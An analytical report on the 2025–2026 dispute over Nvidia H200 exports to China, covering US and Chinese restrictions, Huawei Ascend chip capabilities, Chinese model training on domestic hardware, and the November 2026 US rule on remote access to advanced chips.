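- Nvidia may ship China no more than half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
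- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen who uses the chips remotely, and Nvidia must give Washington a list of remote users in China and seven other countries.

Washington collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when Nvidia brings the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States for testing. The tariff covers advanced chips meant for any customers outside the United States, though it mainly carries out Trump's plan for China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

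The same week, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200 chips were not permitted, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One of the sources described the wording as "basically a ban for now". The officials did not give reasons or say how long the restrictions would last, but they were discussing exemptions for research and universities.

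Later in January, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. No deliveries followed. On 24 February, David Peters, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

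### Two governments disagree about location

The two governments also wanted the chips in different places. Beijing wanted companies to keep them outside mainland China to help domestic chipmakers grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report. A company could then use Nvidia chips in its foreign data centres and Chinese chips at home.

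The US rule of January 2026 made that difficult. It offered the easier review only for users in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. Washington had long worried that such companies would use foreign subsidiaries to get round its controls. A Chinese cloud company that wanted 10,000 H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou might get an American licence but probably not Chinese permission. If it wanted them for Malaysia, Beijing would be more likely to agree, but Washington would probably refuse.

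Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland, although American export law has treated it as part of China since 2020. However, Hong Kong does not have enough power to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, so it was more useful for storing them than for training models.

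### The May 2026 summit and the August deliveries

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to receive H200s. They included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, and each customer could buy up to 75,000, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Nvidia had still not delivered any.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the trip but later said he had not raised the H200 with Chinese officials, according to World Trade Scanner's *US No to Nvidia H200 Chip for China*. Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported that a week after the visit, Nvidia still did not know whether it would be able to sell the chip in China.

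Beijing began to ease its opposition to Nvidia purchases in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the total might be less than 200,000, under half of what Chinese companies had requested. For comparison, a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

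The companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post saw the change as a temporary remedy for a shortage of training compute while domestic chipmakers improved. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington was meanwhile licensing more buyers, but that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July.

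In August the Financial Times reported the first substantial deliveries, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. By then, the paper said, the United States allowed up to 100,000 per company. China's state planner had to approve every purchase.

Three months later, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

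Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in worldwide data centre revenue. At $27,000 per chip, the sales to China would amount to about 89,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have been worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had issued new export rules the day before, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted. Beijing's reluctance may therefore not be the only reason for the halt.

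### Support for Chinese chips

Beijing was also creating customers for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers. Some of these efforts predate the H20 dispute. In March 2024 Shanghai published a plan for Chinese chips to make up more than half of the chips in the city's new AI computing centres by 2025. Beijing's city government set a goal of fully domestic hardware and software for AI computing by 2027. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that officials had asked publicly owned computing centres across the country to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers.

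A quota of this kind can overstate how much computing power Chinese chips provide. If a data centre buys 1,000 Chinese chips and 1,000 Nvidia chips that are four times as fast, it meets a 50 per cent quota, but the Chinese chips provide only 20 per cent of its computing power.

The state was stricter with data centres that received state funding. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new ones to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The order did not cover private companies' own data centres, so officials needed other ways to influence Alibaba and ByteDance.

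One was the discount on electricity that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to large data centres that used Chinese chips, as the Financial Times reported that month. Companies had complained about running costs, because Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than the H20 for the same output. The discount could more than cover the extra electricity, since a data centre that used 40 per cent more at half the price would pay 70 per cent of its former bill. But it would not cover the cost of rewriting software built for Nvidia's chips.

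Leaders and state media also promoted Chinese chips in public. In June 2025 the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, put an interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, on its front page. Ren admitted that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones but argued that linking many of them could make up for it. A few weeks before Xi's New Year address for 2026, the Financial Times reported that the government had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to a list of approved products for public bodies. In the address, Xi praised breakthroughs in China's own chips without naming a company.

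Companies other than Huawei also benefited. In September 2025 state television showed a China Unicom data centre that used chips from Alibaba's design unit. Alibaba had mixed interests, because its model developers wanted Nvidia chips while its chip designers gained from Nvidia's absence. Baidu was in a similar position.

### Published rules and private guidance

The United States published its H200 rule in full, with thresholds for processing speed and memory. China relied mostly on informal guidance.

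| Subject | On the public record | Known through unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| H20, 2025 | The internet regulator's summons to Nvidia and Nvidia's denial | Instructions to companies not to buy |
| H200, January 2026 | The US licensing rule and tariff | The customs order and officials' warnings to companies |
| H200, July to November 2026 | Nvidia's sales figures and US officials' statements | The Chinese limit of about 200,000, the use of Hong Kong and the stockpile there |
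| Data centres | Targets set by Shanghai and Beijing | The national 50 per cent quota and the ban in state-funded projects |
| Electricity | General support for Chinese chips | Discounts of up to half |

Other evidence supports the main claim that Beijing held back purchases. Lutnick told a Senate hearing that the Chinese government had not yet let companies buy H200s, according to New Kerala (2026). Kress said in May 2026 that the H200 had brought in no revenue from China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. Companies that had ordered 2 million chips would be unlikely to buy none for months by choice.

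However, the sales figures cannot show how much of the delay Beijing caused. Chinese buyers had to prove that they would not use the chips for military purposes, and the 25 per cent payment was another complication, TrendForce reported, citing Reuters. Details such as the limit of 200,000 are less certain than the overall policy, because they come from one or two anonymous people describing decisions that officials were still making.

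Informal guidance let Beijing tighten restrictions in January and loosen them in July without amending a law or admitting a change of policy. When journalists asked about the July easing, a Chinese embassy spokesman said only that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent. Companies had to plan data centres around permissions that could change within months.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

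A wish to protect demand for Chinese chips best explains the details of the policy. Lutnick told the Senate that Beijing was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". He had an interest in blaming Beijing for the lack of sales, but the conditions Chinese officials reportedly set fit his account. Officials let companies buy H200s for training, where Chinese alternatives were weakest, and AsiaOne reports that they wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. A chipmaker needs large orders to pay for its next design and customers who will find faults in its software. If Alibaba and ByteDance had received all the H200s they wanted, Huawei would have lost some of its most demanding customers.

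Fear of hidden functions in the chips is another plausible reason, especially for computers that handle government work. The American conditions may have increased that fear, because they required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and Nvidia to give Washington a list of remote users. Even without a backdoor, American officials would learn something from that list about who was using China's best computing clusters. But it is hard to see why Beijing let ByteDance, Tencent and possibly DeepSeek train important models on the H200 if it believed that someone could switch the chip off from abroad. A security threat also does not explain why a company had to show that no Chinese chip would meet its needs.

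In January 2026, Reuters raised another possible explanation, that Beijing might be using the chips to bargain. The customs order came the week Washington formally approved exports, a few months before Trump's visit, and Beijing wanted the United States to relax its limits on other technology, including advanced memory chips. Refusing the H200 was an odd threat, though, since many members of Congress would have been glad if China had bought none. Beijing also loosened its restrictions two months after the summit, when its companies were short of compute, and no American concession explains the timing. Bargaining may have influenced when officials acted, but it does not explain a policy that began with the H20 and outlasted several rounds of trade talks.

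The companies themselves wanted Nvidia's chips. Chinese start-ups named a lack of computing power as the biggest factor holding them back, according to World Trade Scanner. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That comes to 750,000 yuan, or roughly $112,000, for each chip and its share of the server, compared with an official price of about $27,000 for the chip alone.

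So developers were helping to build a Chinese chip industry by accepting higher prices, delays and extra engineering work. The national interest in self-sufficiency may justify that burden, but it falls on companies that Beijing also wants to see compete with American laboratories. The July easing suggests that officials recognised the conflict, since they reduced the pressure where it threatened model training and kept it where Chinese chips were good enough.

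### How much of the market Nvidia lost

Tom's Hardware reported that Huang told investors Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 55 per cent of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Both figures can be roughly right, but they cover only AI chips. The estimates of self-sufficiency elsewhere in this report cover all chips, where China's position is much weaker.

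| Source | Period | What the figure describes | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | About 2021 | AI chips, before the American controls | 95% |
| Bernstein | 2024 | AI chips | 66% |
| Huang | May 2025 | AI chips | 50% |
| IDC | All of 2025 | AI accelerator cards, by number shipped | 55% |
| Huang | October 2025 | Current sales of advanced AI chips | 0% |

The first difference is the period each figure covers. Huang's 95 per cent dates from about four years before the H20 dispute, and Nvidia had lost much of its share before Beijing began to discourage purchases. American controls and Chinese competition must explain most of that earlier loss. IDC's figure covers all of 2025, including the months when Nvidia could still sell the H20, though by October it was selling almost none.

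IDC also counted more kinds of product. Its total was about 4 million cards, of which Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million (41 per cent), including about 812,000 from Huawei. At about $12,000 each, Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in early 2025 amounted to fewer than 400,000 chips. Most of the 2.2 million Nvidia cards were therefore probably other products, such as less powerful cards, or chips that server makers already had in stock.

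Nvidia's share of revenue can differ from its share of cards. If the average Nvidia card cost $12,000 and the average Chinese card $8,000, Nvidia would have about two-thirds of the two groups' combined revenue, compared with 57 per cent of their cards in IDC's figures. If the Chinese cards cost more than Nvidia's, its share of revenue would be smaller than its share of cards. Neither measure shows who supplied the most computing power, because one fast chip can do the work of several slow ones.

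Counting cards could be even more confusing for the following year. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with American export rules. The cards had a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. If Nvidia delivered all of them in one year and other suppliers shipped as many cards as they did in 2025, its share by number would rise to more than 60 per cent, even if it sold no H200s. But Beijing had stopped companies from buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, a year earlier, so Nvidia may not deliver all the cards ordered.

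## 2025 and 2026: how far Chinese chips can train frontier models

Chinese officials began to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 in July 2026, mainly for training. Chinese chips already ran much of the country's inference. In June, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported that AI companies had widely adopted them for inference, but knew of no top Chinese model pretrained on them. Pretraining is the longest stage of training and takes much more computing than post-training.

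### Why training is harder to move than inference

Training a model takes far more chips than running it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1.6 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 13 chips with 128 gigabytes each. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store the latest corrections to the parameters and running averages of earlier corrections. That takes 25.6 terabytes, or 200 chips, before the chips process any text. Developers use thousands more so that training finishes within months.

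Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, matters more for running a model than for pretraining it. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's active parameters again, so slow memory slows the answer. In pretraining, a chip can apply each parameter it reads to many words at once, so calculating speed matters more. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, needs both fast memory and fast calculation, because the model writes huge numbers of practice answers and then learns from them.

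The links between chips matter much more in training than in inference. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange their corrections at every step, and one slow link can hold up all of them. An inference service can divide its users among many small groups of chips, and these groups rarely need to communicate with each other.

Chip failures also disrupt training more than inference. A failure during inference makes a few users wait a little longer, but one during pretraining usually stops the whole run, and engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, or about one every three hours. A developer that needed twice as many chips, each failing twice as often, would face an interruption every 46 minutes.

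Nvidia's software adds to the difficulty. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is a set of tools for programming its chips, and most AI engineers learned on it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Code in a general framework such as PyTorch can often run on either, but much of its speed comes from kernels, small programs that developers tune for a particular chip. Inference runs a finished model with a limited set of kernels, but training needs additional ones to calculate corrections to the model, and researchers keep changing its design.

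### What it costs to leave CUDA

Chinese companies planning for Nvidia stockpiles to run out in early 2026 expected the move to Huawei's chips to take three to six months, according to TweakTown's *China prepares for its AI future without NVIDIA*.

The financial cost is harder to estimate because much of it is lost time. For example, if 100 engineers, each paid $150,000 a year, spend six months rewriting and testing software, their pay comes to $7.5 million. If 10,000 chips sit idle for three of those months, and an hour on each is worth $2, the company loses about $44 million worth of computing time. A delay to a commercially important model could cost more than either.

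With enough engineering work, Chinese chips can train a large model at nearly the same share of their maximum speed as Nvidia's. In May 2025 Huawei's engineers reported that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. DeepSeek had trained V3 at roughly a third of the 16-bit maximum of Nvidia's H800. Huawei's team did, however, have the advantage of working for the company that designed the chips.

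Switching to cheaper hardware can save money. In March 2025 Ant Group put the cost of training on 1 trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with high-performance hardware and 5.08 million with cheaper hardware, 20 per cent less. Bloomberg reported that Ant had used both Chinese and foreign chips. Developers can save this way only if they can buy enough of the cheaper chips.

DeepSeek has since made the move easier for others. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six software tools, including TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as an exchange that helps both companies, since Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

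### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which it began to replace with the 950 series in 2026. The 950PR is for processing users' prompts and for recommendation systems. The 950DT, which has faster memory, is for generating answers and for training.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion calculations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
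|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 780 at 16-bit | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 at 8-bit | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8-bit | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 at 16-bit, 1,980 at 8-bit | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 at 16-bit, 1,980 at 8-bit | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 at 16-bit, 4,500 at 8-bit | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

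The figures for the 950 series come from the plans Huawei announced in September 2025. On paper, a 950DT has about half the speed of an H200 at 8-bit precision and less than a quarter of the B200's. Its links to other chips are faster than those of either Nvidia chip, which suits Huawei's strategy of combining many weaker chips.

These chips are fast enough to train a good model. Training DeepSeek's V3 required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Running at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, 2,048 Ascend 910Cs would finish in about 80 days, compared with the 54 days that pretraining took on the same number of H800s.

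Newer models need much larger clusters. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) roughly estimates that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 30,000 H100s or H200s, 15,000 B200s, 60,000 Ascend 910Cs or 30,000 chips from the 950 series. The last number looks too low, since it implies that a 950 matches an H200. At the 8-bit speeds in the table, a developer would need about 60,000 of the 950s.

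### Trading electricity for performance

In April 2025, Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links. Nvidia's closest equivalent was the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that run slightly faster than the B200. SemiAnalysis estimated the power use of both systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16-bit (thousand trillion calculations per second) | 384 × 0.78 = 300 | 72 × 2.5 = 180 |
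| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per unit of speed | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but draws 3.9 times as much power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. A data centre could match its speed with 120 Nvidia chips drawing about 242 kW. Over a year of continuous use, the CloudMatrix would consume 2.8 million kilowatt-hours more than those chips. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost 1.1 million yuan (about $166,000) a year, or about 2 per cent of the system's purchase price, which the Financial Times put at about $8 million in 2025.

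That is a much smaller problem for China than making the chips. Huawei needs 384 chips to do the work of 120, and each chip from either company contains two large dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Huawei's approach therefore uses a lot of the manufacturing capacity China is short of.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD takes the same idea further. Huawei planned to deliver it in the fourth quarter of 2026, with 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets covering about 1,000 square metres. Its peak speed at 8-bit precision would equal that of about 23 NVL72 racks. It would have 1,152 terabytes of memory, 45 times what the training method described above needs for a model the size of V4-Pro. Peak speed does not measure how often such a large machine will stop during a run of several months.

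### Factories, memory and lithography

SMIC makes Ascend dies at about the 7-nanometre level. Because it has no extreme ultraviolet machines, it must print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more defects.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China, but its total included less powerful products. Huawei also had a stock of dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, and when the research firm TechInsights took apart Ascend 910Cs in 2025, it found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Ascend sales that year therefore overstate what China could make alone.

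Chinese companies ordered 2 million H200s in early 2026. To match the 16-bit speed of those chips, Huawei would need another 2.5 million or so 910Cs, or about 5 million dies at two per chip. If we assume that SMIC gets 32 working dies from each silicon wafer, it would have to process about 13,000 wafers a month for a year. In 2025, analysts estimated its capacity for advanced chips at tens of thousands of wafers a month, but SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on those lines.

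Memory is an even tighter limit. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that can send it data very quickly. The leading makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are all foreign, and the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2.5 million processors would need 20 million stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main HBM maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei has designed its own memory for the 950 series but still needs a factory to make it in large quantities.

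Foreign lithography machines will take China the longest to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Until then, SMIC has to expand with older machines, many from ASML and other foreign suppliers.

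### Which models have used Chinese chips

DeepSeek had the best-known failure. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after R1's success, officials had encouraged the company to train its next reasoning model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy.

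By June 2026 a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The Shenzhen government described this as "full-parameter" training, meaning that the team adjusted the whole model rather than a small addition to it. The cluster had about 128 terabytes of memory, five times what the common method needs. But 快科技 thought that pretraining a somewhat larger model might take 60,000 chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

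There is much stronger evidence that Chinese chips can handle inference. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The model was already serving large numbers of users on the Ascend 950DT. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds with prompts that averaged about 98,000 tokens, and answers then appeared at about 138 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026).

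These speeds do not make the Ascend cheaper to use. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) claims a cost advantage for the 950DT based on revenue figures. It reports that each card brings in 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, compared with 318.1 yuan on another platform. If both platforms charge the same prices, an Ascend card does about 37 per cent as much paid work, so it saves money only if it costs less than 37 per cent as much to own and run.

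Zhipu, also called Z.ai, announced in January 2026 that it had trained a smaller model, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters. Zhipu's large language models can run on several Chinese chips, but it is doubtful that they were also trained on Ascends, as some commentators assumed. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), two people told Reuters that Zhipu had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. One of them said that new American limits on foreign data centres could push the release into 2027. Those limits would hardly matter if Zhipu trained the model only on Chinese chips at home.

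Shen lists LongCat-2.0-Preview, from the delivery company Meituan, among five models trained on Chinese chips. V4-Pro is on the list because of its post-training, so the other models may not have been trained on Chinese chips from the beginning either.

| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | Pretraining and later training | Not one of China's leading models |
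| GLM-Image (Zhipu, 2026) | Pretraining and later training | Small, and makes images |
| LongCat-2.0-Preview (Meituan, 2026) | Training | Unclear whether this covered all of pretraining |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | Post-training by a Huawei-led team | Pretraining probably used Nvidia chips |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) | Inference for large numbers of users | No confirmed training on Chinese chips |
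| GLM-5 series (Zhipu, 2026) | Inference | The next model appears to need Nvidia chips abroad |

In September 快科技 named three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Baidu's Ernie 5.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. None of their developers had advertised training on Chinese chips. Officials would welcome such an announcement, so its absence suggests that the developers trained mainly on Nvidia chips. But a company with foreign business might keep quiet even if it had used Chinese chips, because in May 2025 the US government warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules.

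DeepSeek may provide a clearer test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarises a STAR Market Daily report that the company plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips. If it succeeds, it will have trained a model on Ascend chips, which it could not do in 2025.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Most developers preferred to find Nvidia chips elsewhere. American rules already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even to its data centres in other countries. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet.

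Alibaba and ByteDance were training large language models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to move data.

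The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to the development of Kimi K3 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Offshore computing also made Beijing's guidance against Nvidia easier to follow.

### The US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed most of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going into a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will judge each application separately. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

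The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. To work out a chip's score, one multiplies its speed in trillions of calculations per second by the number of bits in each:

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 units, so the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 chips

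DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, would be 2.7 times the limit. With the 758 that the limit allows, training V3 would have taken about five months instead of 57 days. 快科技's estimate for a model with 2 trillion parameters is about 40 times the limit.

The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as one system, so a Chinese company could not avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several linked sites. It could still use unlinked sites to answer users' questions, but they would be of little use for a large training run. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt, so ByteDance and Alibaba can keep using foreign data centres to suggest videos and products.

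The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Washington may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

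The rule also affects Chinese chip designers. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is an AI chip that needs a licence unless they can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways to show this for designers in China. Reuters reported that TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese companies and steered them towards much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Huawei lost legal access to TSMC in 2020, so the change mainly hurts its Chinese competitors.

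The effects reached data centres within days. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell 7 per cent from the end of October to late November, to $7.19 an hour, while operators in Asia looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. American developers have also contributed to Zhipu's delay by becoming better at preventing distillation from their models.

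### New budgets for 2027

On 2 December 2026, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, China's largest internet companies, were also moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The report relies on four unnamed people, who said the companies had not decided how much to move because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

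| Company | Change for 2027 | Chinese suppliers likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | May move up to half of its Nvidia budget | Enflame, which Tencent backs; Huawei remains its largest Chinese supplier |
| Alibaba | Moving part of a foreign Nvidia budget larger than Tencent's | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Making a similar shift | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Half of that would be 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion. If Tencent lost access to Nvidia entirely, most of the other half would also go to Chinese suppliers.

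Some of this shift had begun before the rule. In a Bloomberg survey reported by Fortune (2026) in July, 60 executives at Chinese companies expected to spend more on Chinese chips. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*, they expected the Chinese share of their AI chip budgets to rise from 30 to 46 per cent within 12 months. The companies were in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, and many probably need chips mostly for inference. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described the same division between inference and frontier training that month. The new budgets differ because they include money that the largest model developers had intended for Nvidia's best chips.

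More money will not immediately produce more chips, because Chinese factories could not keep up with demand, according to Reuters' sources. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly. Tencent's overall spending may fall in 2027, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba said that his company might build less than the 20 gigawatts of data centres in its long-term plan. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". These companies would have little reason to cut their plans if they could easily replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's.

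### What China can now supply itself

China is close to self-sufficient in designing AI chips, connecting them into large systems and running models on them. If foreign companies stopped supplying parts and software, DeepSeek could keep serving V4.1 Flash on the Ascend chips it already has. Chinese engineers have also shown that they can post-train a very large model on domestic hardware.

China is only partly self-sufficient in chip production. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, but it depends on foreign machines that would become much harder to replace or add to if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States tightened their controls. China is further behind in high-bandwidth memory, which it makes too little of, and its extreme ultraviolet lithography is still in the laboratory.

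Pretraining is possible on Chinese chips, as Huawei's Pangu shows, but no leading Chinese developer is known to have produced a frontier model that way. The shortage of chips is now at least as much of an obstacle as their quality. A laboratory with 60,000 working Ascend chips and enough experienced engineers could probably train a very strong model, but it would have to compete for them with every company that has just lost its Nvidia supply.

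## January to June 2026: state shareholders, travel limits and blocked deals

Since 2023 DeepSeek had depended on the profits of the hedge fund High-Flyer and on Liang Wenfeng's personal wealth, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes more money than a hedge fund can easily provide. Between April and June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, and a central state fund became a shareholder. In the same months officials began to require leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. They also ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, a start-up it had already bought.

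### Why Liang sought money

One reason for DeepSeek's reported opening to outside investors was to keep its staff. Rivals were offering its researchers at least double their pay, according to *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026). Luo Fuli, who had helped to design the V2 model, left for Xiaomi in November 2025, and Guo Daya reportedly joined ByteDance. DeepSeek gave employees share options, but no outsider had ever bought its shares, so nobody could say what the options were worth. Selling shares to an outside investor would set a price.

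DeepSeek also spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026). The Information reported revenue of about 475 million yuan for the same period, so DeepSeek spent roughly 23 yuan on infrastructure for every yuan it earned.

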